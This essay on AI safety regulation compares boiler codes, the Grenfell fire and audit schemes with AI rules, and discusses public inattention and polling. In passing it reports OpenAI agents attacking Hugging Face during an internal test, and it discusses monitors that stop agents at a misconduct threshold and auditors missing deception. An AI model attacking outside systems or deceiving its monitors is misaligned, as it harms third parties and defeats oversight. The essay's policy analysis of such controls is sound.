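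California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the policies they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires developers to publish and carry out their policies. Neither law sets the thresholds, so a developer with a vague policy is less likely to be penalized than one with a precise policy. SB 53 also makes developers disclose how far outsiders took part in their assessments, but they can comply by disclosing that no outsiders did.

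The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a risk management framework, but it is voluntary. A presidential order of December 2025 tried to discourage state AI laws, though Zhang and colleagues say that overriding them would generally take an act of Congress. AI developers could therefore have to meet many separate state requirements, as with the boiler with 22 stamps. This is one reason they might come to want a single national standard.

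The European Union has gone furthest in copying the older model. Its AI Act states general duties and leaves the details to technical standards, which European standards bodies are writing. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked for these standards by April 2025, but the work ran late. In July 2026 the EU therefore postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. Those for uses such as screening job applicants will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as elevators, from 2 August 2028.

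Outside experts drafted the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models in about nine months. Developers that don't sign it must show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Those that sign must define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. This is a sensible way to write a standard for models that do not exist yet, although developers still define the tiers.

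China checks more before release. Since 2023, providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment. A 2025 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk and gives numerical criteria for the tests. Most concern content, discrimination and individual rights, and Zhang and colleagues argue that regulators should add tests for catastrophic risks. China's rules show that a government can impose detailed tests on language models, but they aren't evidence that anyone knows which tests would prevent a catastrophe.

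### What an auditor would see

Outsiders could also check developers without waiting for a government inspectorate. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine confidential information, as accountants do when they audit a company's books, and publish conclusions that other people can rely on. Its survey of the field in December 2025 found that most outside evaluators had only the access any customer had, and that the few with better access depended on the developer's goodwill.

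They set out four levels of audit:

| Level | What auditors see | What they do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Run their own tests for a few weeks, interview key staff | Anything the company hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Training and test logs, records of release decisions, past incidents | Repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, careful fraud | $1 million or more |
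| 3 | Every model and process, and internal messages about safety | Watch continuously for years, review big decisions as they happen | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Tamper-evident records from all the hardware | Make surprise inspections, test chips for tampering, pay whistleblowers | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

Only the first level was in use when they wrote. They recommended it for all frontier developers and said the most advanced ones should reach the second level soon. They guessed that the third might be feasible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if companies and governments invested quickly.

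Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate audit of one model can still miss the danger. The company may have a riskier model that it uses only internally, or it may loosen a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may do harm once someone connects it to other tools, and a company with a secure public service may guard its training computers badly. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test, so an audit of the public version of ChatGPT would not have covered them.

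They also want some checks to happen more often than others. Auditors would review a company's management once or twice a year, review it again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in how its products behave. A conclusion would lapse once the facts behind it changed, so a second-level auditor, for example, would confirm that the model on sale is the one the auditors tested.

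The harder problem is who pays the auditors. Financial auditors failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues warn against auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors could easily end up in that position because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The proposed remedies include waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a public body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. From the third level up, someone other than the company under audit would have to pay.

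Boiler insurers had a simpler incentive, because a careless inspection could cost them money. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will make AI risks easier to insure, but some insurers have excluded harm from AI altogether. Insurance also works only if the insurer can survive the losses. The Brockton explosion and fire destroyed about $250,000 worth of property, an amount a large company could pay. An insurer could not pay for a catastrophe that ruined it too, so it would have little financial reason to inspect for the risk of one.

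### Four years for a code, four months for a model

ASME took four years to write its first boiler code. At OpenAI's recent pace, a developer would release about 14 models in that time. Adoption adds more delay. California's safety orders contained the 1914 edition until 1925, when the state adopted the 1924 edition.

The committee could also draw on more than a century of experience with steam boilers, and on almost fifty years of inspection records from Hartford alone. A code is mostly a record of what has worked, and nobody yet has such a record for controlling AI agents.

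Numbers in AI rules can go out of date quickly. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, a model as dangerous as one at the threshold will need only 10²⁴ operations, so the presumption won't cover it. The Commission can change the threshold, but only after it notices the problem.

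British industrialists made the same objection to boiler standards two hundred years ago. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, compares Britain, which left boilers to their owners, with France, which regulated their design. In 1828 a French official circular gave the minimum thickness of a boiler's wall as

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

where t is in millimetres, d is the boiler's diameter in centimetres and n is the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed a wall at least 10.2 millimetres thick. French engineers wanted a safety factor of ten so that even a worn boiler would hold.

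British owners relied on inspection, and from 1859 also on insurance. A Manchester association of boiler users recommended a factor of only five but sent an engineer to each member five times a year. The insurers who followed based their premiums mainly on a boiler's age, because they thought wear caused more explosions than bad design. By the 1880s they insured about half of Britain's 100,000 boilers. Fressoz concludes that the insurers controlled the risk effectively and had far more resources than the French inspectors.

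Britain handled gas worse than France did. Without design rules, some early British gasworks stored gas in old beer barrels, and London didn't set up a board to supervise its gasworks until half a century after France had regulated its own. So a design standard can quickly eliminate the worst practices when engineers already know what they are. France also had the advantage of regulating steam engines early, when it had only about two hundred of them. AI regulators are starting late, as Britain did, because the models are already in wide use.

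For AI, the case for process standards is stronger. Aviation regulators already rely on them for software. A process standard for AI would require a developer to list hazards before training, have outsiders repeat its most important tests, keep records that agents can't alter, and name the person who can stop a run. These requirements don't depend on how the next model works. A few design rules may also last, such as keeping an agent's passwords away from the agent.

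### Compliance on paper

A process standard is also easier to satisfy without making anything safer. At the Hyatt Regency, the engineers followed the procedure in form, since the drawings had a stamp. Kroll and colleagues call this symbolic compliance. One of their examples is companies that produce the minimum paperwork the rules require on sexual harassment, without necessarily reducing harassment.

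The "AUC" in their title is a common measure of prediction models: the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen real case, such as a sick patient, than to a randomly chosen false one. Kroll and colleagues argue that a system that hurts people is unsafe however high its AUC. They describe an American program that used the cost of patients' past treatment to estimate how ill they were and choose who should get extra care. Hospitals and doctors had spent less on Black patients than on others who were just as ill, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. A test of how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this.

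Standards that rely on such scores are easy to game, because a developer can train a model to do well on the test. Kroll and colleagues also criticise NIST's framework for being so flexible that each organisation has to work out what to do. They note that other standards in preparation mainly cover separate components. They also object to audits that look only at a model, and to documents that nobody has shown to reduce harm. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits of the model alone are too narrow, but there is little evidence yet that broader ones make AI companies safer either.

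Kroll and colleagues focus on harms that are already happening and reject questions about hypothetical future AI, but their warning applies at least as much to catastrophic risks. A hospital can eventually compare a program's predictions with what happened to its patients, whereas a company that has filled in every form about preventing an AI takeover gets no such correction until it is too late.

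Agreeing on the consequences beforehand is one way to make a process matter. Google and other large internet companies do this for reliability. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up those minutes, its engineers can hold back new features until it is stable again. Managers can usually overrule the engineers, but must explain why afterwards.

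An AI developer could adopt a similar rule and stop any test after a certain number of unexplained alarms, no matter who is waiting for the results. Kroll and colleagues point out that the internet companies' rule works only because their leaders are committed to it, and that regulation may have to supply this commitment where safety conflicts with a company's interests. A regulator could require the developer to report every decision to overrule the limit to an outside auditor, so that the auditor knows where to look first.

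## Does public inattention to technical detail change the stakes?

Hardly any voters will care how many unexplained alarms a developer tolerates before it stops a test, though an auditor might care a great deal. Public inattention might make a technology physically more dangerous, change who shapes the rules, or mean that nobody makes any rules at all.

Public inattention leaves the physical danger mostly unchanged. An elevator's six ropes hold the car equally well whether or not the passengers know about them. AI differs a little because its users make some of the safety decisions. Someone who gives an agent the password to a bank account has removed a safeguard, perhaps without realising it. But users' attention affects dangers on the developer's side, such as a leaking test environment, only through politics, by changing the rules or who writes them.

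### Do people ignore elevators because they are safe?

People ignore elevators largely because engineers have already made them safe. In Otis's day passengers worried about falling, and they stopped only after falls became rare. So the fact that people can safely ignore elevators doesn't show that they can safely ignore AI.

Public alarm also helped create inspectorates that keep working after the public loses interest. The Brockton explosion led to boiler rules, and the Grand Canyon collision led to the Federal Aviation Agency. Specialists then spent decades on details that almost nobody followed. The United States has no inspectorate for advanced AI, so if people ignore AI now, they will do so at a much earlier stage than they did with elevators.

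The amount of public attention a technology gets is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Road crashes kill roughly 40,000 Americans a year and almost never decide an election. Nuclear power kills very few people for the electricity it produces, yet people have argued fiercely about it for half a century. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic found that people worry more about dangers that seem new, dreadful or outside their control.

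### Who wins when few people are watching

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for policymaking on issues that few voters follow, and argues that organised business tends to win on such issues. He developed the idea in a 2011 book that covered subjects such as the rules for corporate takeovers.

Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each a year and would be worth $5 a year to each of 340 million Americans. The rule costs $1 billion and is worth $1.7 billion, so the country should want it. But each company can justify spending millions of dollars to stop it, while no citizen can justify spending an afternoon reading the draft. (The numbers are invented, but the economist Mancur Olson made the general point in 1965.)

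Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, treats expertise as a more important source of business influence than money. Companies know their own products best, so politicians defer to them. Politicians also pass difficult questions to expert committees, and companies often employ or appoint the experts. Journalists write little about these committees because few readers would be interested. Governments then have no reason to think voters are watching, and Culpepper argues that voters have influence only when governments think they are. People with less money can still win if they get journalists to cover an issue and the public to care about it.

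AI policy in the United States fits much of this description. In April 2026, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterm elections, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in early 2024 about regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation towards its own interests at the public's expense. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews mentioned industry influence over which questions get onto the agenda. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, though most also thought capture had not happened yet.

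Public inattention does not always favour business. Culpepper points out that powerful Danish unions have also done well out of private negotiations. Publicity can help business, as it did when Swiss voters had to decide on an inheritance tax and business associations persuaded many of them that the tax would kill small firms. Companies lose much of their advantage when they disagree with one another.

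Officials can sometimes resist business without help from the public. Simstich (2025), in *Policy Design Below the Political Radar*, studied how Germany designed a scheme that makes producers pay for the waste from single-use plastics. Few voters were paying attention, so Culpepper's theory would predict that business got its way. Simstich argues that expert officials can restrict business in such cases if their own organisation has a strong interest in a different design. Simstich chose this single case because it departs from the usual pattern, so it is evidence that officials can win but not that they often do.

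Whether AI regulators meet Simstich's condition depends on what job a government gives them. Officials whose department exists to promote an industry have little reason to resist it. In 1974 Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. An AI inspectorate would be more likely to stand up to companies if its reputation depended on catching dangerous systems and it could afford to hire people who understand them.

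### Seventy-two deaths in a tower block

Just before one in the morning on 14 June 2017, a fire started in a fourth-floor kitchen at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London. Within about half an hour of the first emergency call, flames had climbed the outside of the building to the roof. Seventy-two people died. Builders had recently covered the tower in panels of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, sandwiched between two thin aluminium sheets.

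The chairman of the official inquiry, which published its final report in September 2024, said all the deaths were avoidable. Much of the report is about technical rules that hardly anyone outside the building industry had heard of. English guidance accepted cladding on tall buildings if it was rated Class 0, a rating based on small laboratory tests of how fire behaves on a material's surface. The surface of these panels was aluminium, so a good rating was little guide to how the plastic inside would burn. In 2001 researchers working for the government had tested similar panels on a large wall, and the panels burned violently. The government did not publish the result or tighten the guidance.

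The inquiry also found systematic dishonesty among manufacturers. It concluded that Arconic, which made the panels, had concealed how much worse they burned when bent into the box shape used at Grenfell. Arconic denies misleading anyone. Celotex, which made most of the insulation, commissioned a test in 2014 of a wall containing its product. Fire-resistant boards at critical points helped the wall pass, but neither the laboratory's report nor the company's marketing mentioned them. The laboratory had belonged to the government until 1997, and by the time of the test it depended partly on fees from manufacturers.

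One fairly junior government official looked after the fire guidance with little supervision. After six people died in a 2009 fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, the coroner asked the government in 2013 to make the guidance clearer. The government had not published a new version when Grenfell burned. The inquiry blamed this partly on a drive to cut regulation, which had led the department to delay or ignore even matters of life and death.

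Culpepper would predict most of this. The government relied on the industry's knowledge, and journalists had little reason to write about Class 0. The department also failed to meet Simstich's condition, since its political leaders wanted fewer rules and an official who proposed more would have been opposing them.

But public inattention did not make the outcome inevitable. Germany had long required non-combustible cladding on buildings taller than about 22 metres, though German voters presumably thought about cladding no more than English voters did. In England, public inattention let a bad rule stay in force for 16 years after the government's own researchers had seen the panels burn. In 2018, when the public was paying attention, the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall.

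Attention from the people at risk was not enough either. A group of Grenfell residents had complained about fire safety for years and wrote in November 2016 that only a catastrophe would expose their landlord's failings. But they could not have known what the manufacturers' tests had found. Users of an AI system are in much the same position if only its developer has seen the test results.

### The case for keeping AI safety rules out of the limelight

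Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Seductive Salience* that more public attention would make AI safety rules worse. Once people hear a lot about AI and jobs, Leicht expects them to blame AI for any rise in unemployment, whatever caused it. Politicians will tie AI to issues they already campaign on, such as corporate power or child safety. Policy will then depend more on economic conditions, such as consumer prices, than on the technical details of AI.

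Leicht accepts this for some issues. Congress would never approve large-scale redistribution to people who had lost their jobs without strong public demand. Angry coalitions are also good at stopping things. One helped defeat attempts in Congress to bar states from regulating AI, although its members, from artists in Nashville to people who fear human extinction, agreed on little else.

Leicht thinks rules for the most capable models are different because a rule that is only roughly right can do more harm than good. For example, a clumsy restriction on releasing models might lead companies to use their best systems only internally, where the public has even less influence over them. Leicht would prefer industry and safety advocates to agree on precise rules before the subject becomes a campaign issue.

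This would delay the public's say, and Leicht admits that the democratic objection "keeps me up, too". Leicht replies that elected politicians are entitled to attempt a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge them on it. Leicht suggests giving them at least until the next presidential election, in November 2028. Developers will probably have replaced their models several times by then.

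Leicht is probably right that few voters could improve the wording of a rule about testing AI agents. The weaker part of Leicht's plan is having industry and safety groups coordinate their political spending to steer politicians away from the subject for a while. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named control of the agenda more often than any other channel of industry influence, so this coordination would strengthen the companies where they may already be strongest.

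Another objection is that AI companies will use public inattention to block rules altogether. Leicht answers that this would be foolish, because the companies would later face an angry public and cruder rules. That is reasonable, but it works only if companies believe that someone can rouse the public. Quiet negotiation would then depend on other people being ready to campaign publicly.

### The case for making noise

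A technology founder draws the opposite conclusion in *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* (2026). Companies lobby when governments are deciding whether to have a rule, when officials draft it, and after it becomes law, but public pressure comes and goes. In Britain, AI companies and their allies have held more than 530 ministerial-level meetings and outnumbered every other voice by 8.7 to 1. The founder thinks safeguards will last only if politicians would lose more in votes by repealing them than they would gain in donations.

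The founder's best example is Britain's Online Safety Act. Molly Russell, aged 14, died in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm material on social media, and her father campaigned for change. The Act that followed covers much more than self-harm, and ministers can keep adding offences to it. It has survived heavy opposition because few politicians want to vote against child safety.

But public pressure often fails. The founder cites a study of nearly 1,800 American policy questions by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, which found that the views of average citizens had almost no independent effect on what the government did. The founder says the study describes quiet politics, where the public pays little attention. That seems doubtful, because Gilens and Page took their questions from national polls, and the issues were already prominent enough for pollsters to ask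 about. The founder also concedes that years of protest have not produced the federal gun laws that campaigners want.

AI companies are at least divided, which Culpepper would count as a weakness. Leading the Future, a political network whose backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with about $100 million and supports candidates from both parties (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that opposes it.

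Local fights over data centres give some idea of what loud AI politics looks like. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot contests that affected data centres, and the side against development won 40. Voters complained about electricity bills, water use and environmental damage. In focus groups, people called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether companies would use them for surveillance.

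None of these local votes changes how anyone tests an AI model, so they fit Leicht's prediction that public attention will fall on something other than precise safety rules. But Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor whom Mills quotes, warns against dismissing the objections as irrational. People who live beside a data centre may pay for it through their electricity bills while its owners live elsewhere, and they can object to that without understanding AI.

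The founder and Leicht disagree less than their titles suggest. Neither wants the public to write regulations. The founder wants voters to make the problem impossible to ignore while experts draft rules that work. They mainly disagree about whether anyone can direct public attention once it arrives. Grenfell partly supports each of them. Public inattention let the bad guidance last, but the attention that ended it came from 72 deaths, and nobody could have planned that as a campaign.

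### What voters want and what they vote on

Surveys suggest that voters are less crude about AI than Leicht fears. The AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 to choose between pairs of policies. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives these results:

| First option | Second option | Chose the first | Chose the second |
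|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards | A ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A local data centre with safeguards | A ban on that data centre | 47% | 38% |

Support for a ban rose from 38% to 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no rules specific to AI. Voters in a local referendum usually have no third option, which may help explain why opponents of data centres won so often. The towns that held votes were also towns where people were already fighting over data centres.

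These answers show which general approach people prefer, but not whether they have thought about what a safety standard would contain. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) asked people in the United States, Germany and Italy how chatbots such as ChatGPT work and offered three answers. Only 24% chose the correct answer, that chatbots work by prediction, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

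Few voters treat AI as a priority, even if they think it is likely to cause human extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the online magazine The Argument conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

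That leaves only about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI as a priority. So about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely made AI a priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these figures rough, but believing that AI will probably kill everyone seems to make very little difference to what people vote on. Some people who say they expect extinction may not mean it literally, and others may not see what their vote could do about it.

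### Polls after the summer of 2026

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face became public in July 2026. Polls taken since then suggest that Americans are more worried about AI. In a YouGov poll from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). Later that month, 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). By early October, most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought the administration and Congress weren't taking the risks seriously enough (Political Wire, *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously*, 2026).

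It is harder to tell whether salience rose, because pollsters asked about it in different ways. An October survey that EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes let people name several issues, and the pollster Brent Buchanan asked after the election what had driven people's votes:

| Date in 2026 | What people had to say about AI | Share | Reported by |
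|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May–3 June | It is one of my top two issues | 6% | Jain |
| 8–12 October | It is among the most important issues for my vote | 35% | EconoTimes |
| After 3 November | It drove my vote | 1% | Mills |

The jump from 6% to 35% is at least partly due to the change of question. In the October survey, 85% named the economy and 64% named the war with Iran, so AI was still far down the list. According to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026), about four in ten voters on election day called the economy the most important issue, and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. That left about three in ten for all other issues combined.

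Concern about AI therefore probably rose after the summer, but AI remained a low priority when people decided how to vote. These polls can't separate the effect of the hack from the effects of electricity bills or fear of losing jobs. When Buchanan's firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians could probably regulate AI without losing many votes, but they also risk little by doing nothing.

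This may partly explain why Congress has moved so slowly on AI. Voters also have no obvious party to turn to. Labow reports that 39% of adults trust neither party to do a good job on AI, and in a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% agreed with neither party's policies on it. Leicht might welcome this, because a compromise is easier before the parties have taken sides.

How much voters care about an issue can also change suddenly. Jain recalls that polls gave little warning of how much the end of the constitutional right to abortion would hurt Republicans in 2022, because voters had not yet felt its effects. A serious AI accident could cause similarly sudden concern about AI, and Congress would then be writing rules in a hurry.

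### Can campaigners make people care?

Battiston and colleagues tested whether political messages about AI move people to act. They surveyed 11,418 people in October and early November 2024 and published the results in March 2026. Some people read an invented politician's statement about AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced, and the rest read nothing. Everyone then said whether they thought politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions.

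Among people who read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by 3 and 3.5 points. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

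Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation and that this helps explain why politicians avoid the subject. Advocates of regulation would most likely use the pessimistic message, which did not reduce mobilisation, so the result is less discouraging for them than it sounds. Also, the statements were about jobs and the economy, and people read them well before the incidents of 2026. The gap between what people said and what they did was much larger than any effect of the statements, and only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign a petition.

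*Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones* describes a British trial by the Social Change Lab that was more encouraging for campaigners. In the trial, 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI, and by the end more than a quarter had signed a real petition for regulation. Environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

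If these results hold elsewhere, campaigners can most easily attract attention with the harms least related to losing control of an AI system. The founder hopes that rules written for nearer harms, such as independent testing and incident reporting, will also help with the larger ones, but calls this the least proven part of the argument. A law that made developers report what their agents do without permission would help with both kinds of harm, but a law on data centres' water use would not help with the larger ones.

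### What the public has to decide

In the 1980s Frank Layfield led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell, in England. He concluded that public opinion should underlie decisions about risk, and that people had too little information to understand how the safety regulator made those decisions. In 1988 the regulator published its reasoning and invited comments. It proposed that a large industrial plant should expose nobody living nearby to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and set a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations. Inspectors could then check reactor designs against these limits without asking the public about engineering details.

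Chauncey Starr wanted engineers and society to divide the work in the same way. Knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone special authority to decide whether its benefits justify a 1-in-1,000 chance of disaster, or whether people who get few of the benefits should share the danger. Experts don't even agree on what AI regulation is for. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed suggested 14 goals, from preventing harm to encouraging innovation.

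Voters can decide such questions through the politicians they elect, as long as somebody puts the questions to them in a form they can answer. Public inattention matters most for AI on these questions, because AI companies now mostly answer them on everyone's behalf and few people outside the field know it.

Other decisions need competent people whose work someone else checks. The public doesn't need to vote on where to put the temperature sensors in a fire test, but someone independent of the manufacturer should have looked at what was next to them. The official in charge of England's fire guidance needed a superior who asked about the 2001 test. The FAA similarly missed important details of the 737 MAX. For AI, outside inspectors would need to see the raw test results and be able to publish what they find.

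The two kinds of decision are sometimes hard to separate, because a technical setting can contain a judgement about risk. Suppose a monitor stops an agent whenever it estimates that the chance of misconduct is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% interrupts the developer less often but exposes everyone else to more harmful actions that the monitor misses. Few legislators could say which threshold is right. But if the developer has to publish what share of harmful actions the monitor misses at each setting, legislators can ask why it chose a setting that misses one in 50 when another would miss one in 500.
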